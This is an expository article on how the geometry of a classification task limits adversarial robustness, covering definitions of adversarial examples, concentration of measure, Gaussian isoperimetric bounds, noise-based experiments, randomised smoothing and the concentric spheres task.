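# Limits on robustness set by the geometry of a classification task

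## What it means for a task to limit robustness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "peacock". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the fact that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that its labels stay correct under small alterations. Most research on the problem aims to build better models or find ways to fool them. A smaller body of theoretical work examines whether the classification task itself can make it impossible for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. The answer depends on geometry, specifically how the inputs of each class are spread through the space of possible inputs, how far apart the classes are, and which measure of distance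 is used to limit the alterations.

### The parts of a task

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a typical case in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer neural network trained on more than a million photographs, correctly labels a picture of a peacock. An algorithm with access to the network's internal workings then computes a slight change to the pixels. The changed picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a scorpion. Other equally invisible changes produce the labels "Rottweiler" and "toaster".

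A photograph with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional space. The input distribution describes how probable each photograph is. The true labelling, c, assigns every point its correct label, which for photographs might be the judgement of a human viewer. A classifier, h, is any function that gives each input a label, such as SqueezeNet or an enormous lookup table. An adversary may replace an input x with any point x′ within a distance ε of it, called the perturbation size. The task consists of the input distribution, the true labelling, the distance measure and ε, but not the classifier.

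Robustness depends on how we measure the size of a perturbation. Suppose an adversary changes each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01. The perturbation's largest single change, or ℓ∞ norm, is 0.01, and its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, is 1. Changing one pixel by 1 gives the same Euclidean length but an ℓ∞ norm 100 times as large. A classifier can therefore be robust under one distance and fragile under the other, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means.

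Robust error is the probability that an adversary can make a classifier h mislabel an input by perturbing it by at most ε. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) defines it, for an input x with label y, as the probability that some permitted x′ has h(x′) ≠ y. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. It can only grow with ε, because a larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation, including none. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses a simple upper bound: robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the probability that an input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes.

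### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

The phrase "wrong label" hides an ambiguity. The adversary has moved the input, and the new point may have a different true label from the old one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare the label h(x′) with:

- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier mislabels the perturbed input by that input's own true label.
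- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label changes, whether or not either label is right.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The label differs from the true label of the original input. The formula of Hanneke and Shaeiri follows this definition.

A task with one-dimensional inputs is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below, and ε is 0.05. A slightly wrong classifier switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6, so its error set, the inputs it labels wrongly, runs from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the inputs from which the adversary can succeed gives the first row of the table below.

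| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Switches at 0.5 (perfect) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 55% | 0% | 50% |

The differences come from how the definitions treat individual inputs. The adversary can move 0.47 to 0.51, where the true label is 1 but the classifier that switches at 0.6 still outputs 0. Only the error-region definition counts this as an error, because the classifier's output has not changed and still matches the true label of 0.47. Moving 0.57 to 0.61 changes the output from wrong to right, yet the prediction-change definition counts this as a success for the adversary. Moving 0.62 to 0.58 is a success under all three definitions.

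The perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because it makes no mistakes that a perturbed input could reach. Under the other two definitions, it fails on every input near the true boundary, even though it classifies each perturbed input correctly.

Diochnos and colleagues also point out that the definitions agree if the classifier labels the original inputs correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the true label. The second condition means there is a gap between the classes. If the inputs in the example lie only between 0 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 1, and ε is 0.1, then under every definition the classifier that switches at 0.6 has a robust error of 1 in 14 and the perfect classifier has a robust error of zero. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, regard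 both conditions as approximately true of accurate image classifiers under small perturbations.

Without such a gap the disagreement can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of bits that answer "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1, and counted how many bits an adversary must flip on average over random strings. If the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule lists 5 of those bits, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips, so the classifier looks robust by the prediction-change measure. But causing an error takes at most 6 flips, because setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1 usually makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

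In high dimensions, counting changed predictions and counting errors can give different results at almost every point. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues consider points spread uniformly over the unit sphere in n dimensions, with each point's true label given by its hemisphere. The squared coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/n, and Markov's inequality bounds the share of points far from the equator. For n = 10,000, at least 99% of points lie within 0.1 of it. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to gather close to every set of non-negligible size. A perturbation of just over 0.1 can therefore change the perfect classifier's prediction at nearly every point without ever causing an error.

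Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this definition is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. That choice is harmless for a benchmark with well-separated classes, but it can change whether a theorem's conclusion covers perfect classifiers, so a reader has to check which definition the proof uses.

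### A claim about every classifier

A task limits robustness if every measurable classifier has robust error of at least β on it, for some stated β above zero. A classifier is measurable if the set of inputs it assigns to each label has a well-defined probability, which is true of any classifier a computer can run. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) calls such bounds "classifier-agnostic".

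The threshold task with uniform inputs has such a limit under the corrupted-instance definition. Each input x between 0.4 and 0.5 has a different true label from the input x + 0.1, and the adversary can move either one to their midpoint, x + 0.05. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint, it is wrong for one of the two inputs. These pairs cover a fifth of all inputs, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 10%. The classifier that switches at 0.5 has exactly this error, so 10% is the optimal robust error, the lowest that any classifier can reach.

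Under the other definitions, a limit needs an extra condition. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has zero robust error, so a limit can cover only classifiers that already make some mistakes. A classifier that always gives the same answer never changes its prediction, so a prediction-change limit has to exclude it, for instance by requiring that no class receive more than half of the input space. These conditions restrict what the classifier does on the task, but not how it is built.

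A task limit applies to every possible classifier for a given task. The classical no-free-lunch theorem is weaker in this respect, since it shows only that each learning algorithm fails on some task, which may differ from one algorithm to another. More data, a larger network or a new training method cannot get around a task limit, because the result of training is still a function from inputs to labels, and the limit covers all such functions. A single robust classifier would therefore refute a proposed limit, even if nobody knew how to train it.

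### Limits with other causes

A task can permit a robust classifier that we are unable to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Only the first is a limit set by the task. Later work has added detail to the other three and removed some of those obstacles.

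**Sample size.** Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For a class of classifiers with VC dimension v (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), coming within α of the best robust error in the class takes on the order of v/α² examples, or v/α if some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Montasser (2026) independently obtained the v/α rate in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Particular distributions can still require more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning. The theorem also doesn't remove limits set by the task, because its guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class. If that classifier has a robust error of 10%, the guarantee is 10% plus α.

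**Computing time.** Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that can be learned robustly from a modest number of examples, but only in exponentially many steps if the learner uses statistical queries. Most standard learning algorithms fit this statistical query model. The obstacle depends on the data distribution. For Gaussian inputs, Lange and colleagues gave an algorithm that returns a robust classifier, and for small enough perturbations its running time nearly matches the known lower bound for learning the same class without requiring robustness.

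Some limits on robustness come from the size or type of model. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that, for a broad range of distributions in d dimensions, fitting noisy training data with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) shows that there are tasks for which every accurate network of a given architecture is unstable, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists.

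**Training procedure.** *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of the usual training method, leads certain two-layer networks to fragile solutions on data for which robust networks exist. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, found that changing the network's activation function can lead the same kind of training towards a robust solution. Training that moves towards the right solution may still be too slow to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that with two neurons and two training points, the shortfall from the best possible margin shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

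### Which published results leave the classifier free

Many papers use the word "inevitable" or a similar one, but not all of them prove task limits. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues compares twelve results by what each assumes about the classifier, the data and the norm. Six of them restrict the classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) treat linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2018) treat linear and quadratic ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019) replace a network with its linear approximation near each input, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) study networks with random weights. The remaining two, both with Bastounis as an author, concern neural networks of given dimensions and include proofs that robust networks exist for the same data, so the limits they prove do not come from the task.

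The survey's comparison lists the other six as applying to an arbitrary classifier: Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), Gilmer and colleagues (2018), Shafahi and colleagues (2019), Tsipras and colleagues (2019), Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), and Sutton and colleagues (2024). The description fits Sutton and colleagues less well, since their analysis starts from a linear classifier and then extends to curved boundaries. All six achieve this generality by making assumptions about the data. The inputs may have to come from a smooth function of Gaussian noise, from two concentric spheres, or from classes that are not too tightly packed. Whether such a result applies to photographs therefore depends on whether photographs meet its assumptions, which cannot be determined by inspecting a classifier such as SqueezeNet.

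A task limit guarantees that a damaging perturbation of the allowed size exists, but Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding it may be computationally infeasible. According to the survey, three of the six results that apply to an arbitrary classifier include an algorithm for the attack (Tsipras et al., Tyukin et al. and Sutton et al.).

The distinction matters in practice because the search for better models has gone poorly. Bastounis and colleagues cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who has found defences from leading conferences surprisingly easy to overcome. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, and argue that such rules, worded generally and without numbers, must take the inevitability results into account. If a model or training method is at fault, a defender should keep looking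 for a better one. If the task itself sets the limit, that search is wasted effort, and the defender has to change the task by adding a sensor that separates the classes more widely, merging classes that the adversary can confuse, or restricting how far anyone can alter an input before it reaches the classifier.

Bubeck and colleagues observe that people seem to classify ordinary photographs robustly and with a low error rate. This is a well-known reason to doubt that the task itself limits robustness for such images, since one such classifier is enough to refute a limit. The evidence is not conclusive, because researchers have built images intended to mislead people who have little time to look. Still, anyone who claims a task limit for natural images needs to show that the data meet the premises of the theorem.

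## Why most inputs lie close to a small set of errors

In many high-dimensional spaces, most inputs lie close to a classifier's error set even when the classifier is right 99% of the time and the set has a probability of only 1%. This holds whatever the set's shape or location. It gives the simplest kind of task limit, which covers every classifier with a non-negligible error rate.

### From the equator to the concentration function

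Dividing a vector of n independent standard normal numbers by its length gives a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions. The squares average 1, so they add up to about n, and the vector's length is close to √n. Each coordinate of the point is therefore roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n.

The first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere can be treated as its height above the equator. In three dimensions, half of all points are more than 0.5 above or below the equator. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of the height is 0.01, so a point 0.1 from the equator is ten standard deviations away. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared height, gives only an upper bound of 1% on the share of points that far away. Under the normal approximation, the share is about 1 in 10²³.

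The choice of north pole was arbitrary, so the points within about 0.1 of any hemisphere cover almost the whole sphere. Paul Lévy extended this to sets of any shape by showing that, among sets of equal probability, spherical caps such as hemispheres have the smallest neighbourhoods. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a convenient form of the result. If a set covers at least half the sphere, the points farther than r from it have probability at most 2exp(−cnr²), where the constant c does not depend on the set or on n.

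The concentration function extends this idea to other spaces. For a distance b, α(b) is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, α(0.05) is 45%, because the points farther than 0.05 from the lower half are those above 0.55. If inputs are split equally between two distant clusters, α(b) stays at one half until b reaches the gap between them. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even when b is much smaller than the typical distance between two inputs.

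### The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian inputs

Suppose the inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, meaning that every coordinate is an independent standard normal number. Let E be any set of probability a, and let P(E_ε) be the probability of its ε-neighbourhood under Euclidean distance. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved in the 1970s that

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε).

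Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

The right-hand side is the exact probability of the neighbourhood when E is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. For example, if E is the set of inputs whose first coordinate is below t, it has probability Φ(t). Its neighbourhood is the set of inputs whose first coordinate is below t + ε, with probability Φ(t + ε). The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other set with the same probability as E has a less probable neighbourhood.

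For a classifier with 1% error, the ε-neighbourhood of the error set reaches probability one half when −2.33 + ε = 0, so half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. These distances are small when n = 3,072, the number of values in a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels. A typical input then has length √3072, or about 55, and two random inputs are about 78 apart. If an adversary could spread a perturbation of length 2.33 evenly over the coordinates, each would change by only 0.042, compared with its standard deviation of 1.

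Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | 99% of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 7.94 | 10.27 |

The formula doesn't include the dimension n, so these distances stay the same as n grows. The dimension still matters because typical inputs get longer, which makes the distances smaller relative to them. With 150,528 values, as in a 224 × 224 colour picture, a typical input has length 388, and a distance of 2.33 is 0.6% of that.

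The distances in the table are upper bounds, and inputs lie closer to error sets of other shapes. Suppose a classifier in 3,072 dimensions errs on the longest 1% of inputs. Lengths vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the median input is about 1.6 from an error instead of 2.33. The inequality also implies that a neural network with an intricate decision boundary cannot do better here than one with a flat boundary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) adds that a set whose boundary is nearly as small as possible for its probability must be close to a half-space.

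### The theorem for concentrated spaces

Few distributions have an isoperimetric inequality as exact as the Gaussian one. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that an upper bound on the concentration function is enough to prove that most inputs lie close to a small set of errors. Their theorem uses the error-region definition, under which the adversary succeeds by reaching any input that the classifier labels wrongly.

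Suppose the classifier has an ordinary error rate a, and α(b₁) < a for some distance b₁. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If α(b₂) ≤ γ for some distance b₂, then at least a fraction 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

Let S be the set of inputs farther than b₁ from every error. If S had probability at least one half, then by the definition of α, the points within b₁ of S would have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − a. Since the error set has probability a, some error would then lie within b₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b₁ of an error. Applying the definition of α to that majority shows that at most γ of the inputs are farther than b₁ + b₂ from every error.

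For standard Gaussian inputs, α(b) is exactly Φ(−b), and the theorem gives the same distances as before, 2.33 and 4.65. If we use only the standard upper bound α(b) ≤ ½exp(−b²/2), the distances increase to 2.80 and 5.59. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept similarly worse constants so that their theorem covers many more spaces.

They work out the consequences for normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces with α(b) ≤ k₁exp(−k₂nb²) for constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are scaled so that typical inputs are about 1 apart. Spheres, Gaussian distributions and solid cubes all qualify, as do some spaces without Euclidean distance, such as strings of independent symbols. In such a family, half of all inputs lie within about

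√(ln(k₁/a) / (k₂n))

of an error. The distance shrinks like 1/√n, and the error rate enters only through the square root of a logarithm. With k₁ close to 1, improving the error rate from 1% to 1 in 10,000 increases the distance by a factor of only 1.4. Even if the error rate falls as the dimension grows, the distance still tends to zero unless the error rate falls exponentially in n.

The proof uses only the error set's probability, so it also applies to any other region the adversary aims for. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend it this way to targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants one particular wrong label. If a classifier labels 0.1% of standard Gaussian inputs "toaster", half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.09 of a point with that label.

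### What the argument assumes

The theorem places no limit on a perfect classifier, however concentrated the space. As a approaches zero, Φ⁻¹(a) goes to minus infinity and the lower bound on the neighbourhood's probability goes to zero.

The theorem places no limit on classifiers that make no errors, but it still constrains near-perfect ones. For half of all standard Gaussian inputs to lie at least a tenth of their typical length from the nearest error, a classifier in 3,072 dimensions needs an error rate below about 1.5 in 100 million. In 150,528 dimensions the rate must be below about 1 in 10³²⁹, which no test could distinguish from zero. The exception matters more for the argument from human vision. If human judgement defines the true labels, people make no errors by definition, so their apparent robustness doesn't refute the theorem.

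The premise that the distribution is concentrated also implies that the classes lie close to one another. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and two classes each have probability one half. By the same inequality, at least 98% of the inputs in one class lie within 2.33 of a member of the other. A classifier with 1% error has errors within 2.33 of half the inputs, but few people would find these errors surprising, because a perturbation of that size can also change an input's true class.

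The argument is more convincing when applied to each class separately. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes this family of results as combining ordinary test error with "concentrated class-conditional distributions", meaning that each class is concentrated on its own. For example, two standard Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions might have centres 40 apart, with each input's true label being that of the nearer centre. The inputs as a whole are not concentrated, because almost none lie between the two clusters. But if a classifier errs on 1% of each class, half of the inputs in each class are within 2.33 of an error. The true boundary is typically 20 away, so these nearby errors are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

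The same task also has a perfect classifier, which picks the nearer centre and is robust for nearly all inputs at any perturbation size well below 20. The limit therefore depends entirely on the errors. It shows that a small error rate is enough to put most inputs close to an error, but it does not explain why a classifier must make errors.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested whether photographs meet this premise by estimating concentration from image samples. It concluded that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable.

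The Gaussian inequality uses Euclidean distance, so its numbers can mislead if the adversary's changes are limited by a different measure. For example, two half-spaces in 3,072 dimensions can each have probability 1% and a median Euclidean distance of 2.33 from the inputs. One contains the inputs whose first coordinate is below −2.33, and the other contains the inputs whose coordinates sum to less than −2.33 × √3072.

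An ℓ∞ limit lets the adversary change every coordinate by at most a fixed amount. From a median input, reaching the second half-space takes a change of 0.042 in each coordinate, while reaching the first still takes a change of 2.33 in one coordinate, more than twice its standard deviation. The Euclidean theorem gives the same bound for both half-spaces, so bounding robustness to an ℓ∞ adversary requires a concentration bound in the ℓ∞ norm.

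### Random noise around a single image

Gaussian noise follows a concentrated distribution even if photographs don't, and an experimenter can add it to any photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to avoid assuming that the data are concentrated. They take one correctly classified image x₀ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values. They assume the noise doesn't change the correct label, so a noisy copy counts as an error if the classifier labels it differently from x₀.

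If the classifier errs on a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the Gaussian inequality with distances measured in units of σ, and it holds for any classifier and any image.

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the bound is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to a typical noisy copy than the original image is. The effect depends on the dimension. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the bound.

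An attacker, however, usually starts from the clean image x₀, and the theorem does not bound the distance from x₀ to the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, this distance is also −σΦ⁻¹(μ). But a classifier that errs on exactly those pictures more than 5.71 from x₀ still misclassifies about 1% of the noisy copies, and half of all the copies are within about 0.16 of an error, while the clean image is 5.71 away from any. Only measurement can determine whether real networks behave more like this classifier or one with a flat boundary.

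Ford and colleagues made such measurements on networks from 2019, using CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss.

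Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from a CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from attacked images, and its errors were farther away than predicted. In one example with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 from the clean image, and the attack found one at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the noise's typical length of 31.4. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

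In the five networks tested, the measured distance from noisy copies of inputs to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. An attack can miss the nearest error and overestimate this distance, so the true distances may be further below the maximum.

The experiments support the view that these networks err often enough under noise to explain why errors lie close to the clean image, without any strange feature of the decision boundary. They also show that adversarial examples are hard to remove. For noisy copies with σ = 0.6, raising the median distance to the nearest error above 5 requires an error rate below 1 in 10¹⁵. A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

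The one clear exception was a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appeared to have learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat. Robustness of clean images to one kind of perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy under noise.

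In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a small successful attack on each vulnerable image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a chosen multiple of the attack's length. On two-class problems from CIFAR-10, perturbations up to twice as long as the attack caused an error on 0.17% of vulnerable test images. This rose to 2.6% for perturbations up to five times as long and 41% for those up to ten times as long. For the standard ImageNet networks ResNet50 and VGG19, perturbations up to ten times as long affected only 2.5% and 1.4% of images, respectively.

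The same geometry explains both these results and the link between noise and attacks. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so only a small part of it points towards the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of noise of a fixed length crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with dimension. With such a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the noise would have to be about 16 times as long as the shortest attack for 2,000 tries to have an even chance of finding an error. The CIFAR-10 networks failed at a somewhat smaller multiple, either because their boundaries curve or because the attack didn't find the nearest error.

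A classifier can pass a test with thousands of noisy images and still have errors very close to the originals. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. A small benefit is unsurprising given the inequality, since cutting the error rate under noise from 10% to 1% raises the maximum median distance to the nearest error only from 1.28σ to 2.33σ.

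### The same formula as a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, a defence that uses noise, applies a base classifier to many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if the base classifier gives the same label to a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies, the smoothed classifier returns that label for every input within a Euclidean distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original.

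The worst case is again a half-space. When the input moves a distance d, the share of noisy copies with the original label is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, this guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a radius of 0.23. In the example of Ford and colleagues, the same number was the greatest possible median distance from a noisy copy to an error of the base classifier. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different classifiers and different starting points.

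The slow growth of Φ⁻¹ also limits the guarantee. In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, this shows only that p is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ increases the radius, but the added noise hides more of the picture.

The limits for concentrated distributions also apply to smoothed classifiers. In the task with two Gaussian classes 40 apart, if a smoothed classifier errs on 1% of each class, about half of the inputs have an error within a distance of 2.33. On those inputs, no valid certificate for a correct label can extend beyond that distance, whatever the noise level.

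## The concentric spheres task

The isoperimetric inequality limits how far a set of errors can be from typical inputs, but it doesn't determine how a trained network's errors are arranged. This is hard to study with photographs, because nobody knows their distribution or can check the label of every possible picture. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems with an artificial task. The classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a larger sphere with the same centre.

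### The task and its exact solution

Each input is a point in d dimensions, chosen uniformly at random from one of the two spheres, and each sphere is used with probability one half. The outer sphere has radius 1.3, a choice that Gilmer and colleagues describe as a bit arbitrary.

The true label depends only on a point's length. A classifier that labels a point "outer" whenever its length is above 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its label for any input. No classifier can do better, because perturbations of length 0.15 can move an inner point x and the outer point 1.3x to the same point, 1.15x. For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are typically √2 (about 1.41) apart.

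Because the distribution is known, an experimenter can draw as many fresh inputs as needed and compare a trained network with the exact solution. The experimenter can also vary the dimension while keeping the radii fixed. A point that moves along its sphere keeps its true label and remains equally probable, so an error found there cannot be attributed to an unrealistic input.

### How far away the errors can be

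Let E be the set of inner-sphere points that a classifier mislabels, and let p ≥ 1/2 be its accuracy on that sphere. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the mean Euclidean distance from a random inner-sphere point to E is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. They prove this by finding the error set with the greatest mean distance for a given p and calculating that distance.

The mean distance to E equals the integral, over all r ≥ 0, of the probability that a point lies farther than r from E. By Lévy's theorem, among all sets of the same probability, a spherical cap has the largest share of points farther than r from it, for every r. A cap therefore also has the largest mean distance.

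We can take the cap to be the set of points whose first coordinate exceeds some height t. This coordinate is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so the cap has probability 1 − p when t = a/√d, where a = Φ⁻¹(p).

A point at height x₁ below the cap has to rise by t − x₁ to reach it. Near the equator the sphere is almost vertical, so the distance is about the same as the rise. Points already in the cap have distance zero. Averaging over the normal distribution of heights gives a mean distance of about

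(aΦ(a) + φ(a)) / √d,

where φ is the standard normal density. For small error rates this is almost exactly a/√d. The published proof sketch multiplies the distance by √2, which is unnecessary near the equator but doesn't affect the order of magnitude.

In 500 dimensions, the mean distance can be at most 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and at most 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. In 10,000 dimensions, these limits fall to 0.023 and 0.052.

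The perfect classifier has a margin of 0.15. In 500 dimensions, the bound on the mean distance falls below this margin only if a classifier errs on more than about 1 in 2,500 inner points. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier needs an error rate below 1 in 10¹⁶ to keep the mean distance above 0.15.

### Errors in a network that passed 20 million tests

The first experiment used 500 dimensions and a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on 50 million fresh samples. It then classified 10 million random points from each sphere without error.

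They next searched for errors with a form of projected gradient descent that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the search on the sphere, so every error it finds is a genuine input with a known label. On average, the nearest error found was 0.18 from a random starting point. When the search could also enter the space between the spheres, it found points classified as "outer" at an average distance of 0.08 from the inner sphere, about half the ideal margin. The errors on the sphere are evidence against some researchers' suggestion that adversarial examples exist only away from the data.

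The network's errors are closer to typical points on the inner sphere than its accuracy requires. It made no errors on 10 million samples from that sphere, so its error rate there is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. An error set that small could be at a mean distance of at least 0.22. A spherical cap of errors at a mean distance of 0.18 would contain about 3 in 100,000 samples, or about 300 of the 10 million.

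Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain how such an accurate network can make these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the decision boundary is close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice that includes the direction of an error found by the search, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently labels some points of length above 2 as "inner". In a slice spanned by two such directions, it mislabels the outer sphere's entire cross-section. Random sampling misses these regions because they make up a tiny fraction of the 500-dimensional space. The search could find errors even at lengths of 0.6 and 2.4, far from the true boundary.

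The problem appeared only in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a network trained on 100 samples made no visible errors on either circle. The highest dimension in which the researchers trained a ReLU network and found no errors was around 60. Finding no errors doesn't prove that a network has none. The theorem also doesn't imply a threshold at any dimension, since it assumes a given error rate.

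### A network whose errors can be checked exactly

To avoid relying on a search, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", in which each hidden unit squares its input. After a suitable rotation of the input into coordinates z₁, ..., z_d, this network answers "outer" exactly when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + ... + α_dz_d² > 1.

The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid with learned coefficients αᵢ, one for each axis. The network classifies every point correctly if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If some αᵢ is above this range, the network mislabels the inner-sphere points on that axis, and if some αᵢ is below it, the network mislabels the outer-sphere points on that axis.

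The quadratic network reached a perfect solution after training on 50 million fresh samples in 500 dimensions. It still made no errors on 20 million random test points when trained repeatedly on a fixed set of a million samples, but most of its coefficients were wrong.

The reported number of wrong coefficients differs between runs and between versions of the paper. The final version's text gives 325 of 500, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. The caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives 394 for a network trained on only 100,000 samples, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹. An earlier version of the text gave 394 for the million-sample run.

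A network with wrong coefficients can still be accurate because a typical input spreads its length over all the axes. The weighted sum is then close to the average coefficient, and the errors in individual coefficients cancel. Gilmer and colleagues use the central limit theorem to estimate how often these errors fail to cancel on the inner sphere. The resulting error rate is about Φ(μ/σ), where μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)².

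Suppose half of the 500 coefficients are 0.55 and the other half are 1.04. Every coefficient is wrong, yet the estimated error rate is only a few in 10²⁴ on either sphere. A typical inner-sphere point is about 0.49 from the nearest error on its sphere, so many wrong coefficients mean that errors exist, but not that they are close. The paper acknowledges that estimates this far into the tail are rough. In this example, the exact error rate is about 40 orders of magnitude smaller than the estimate.

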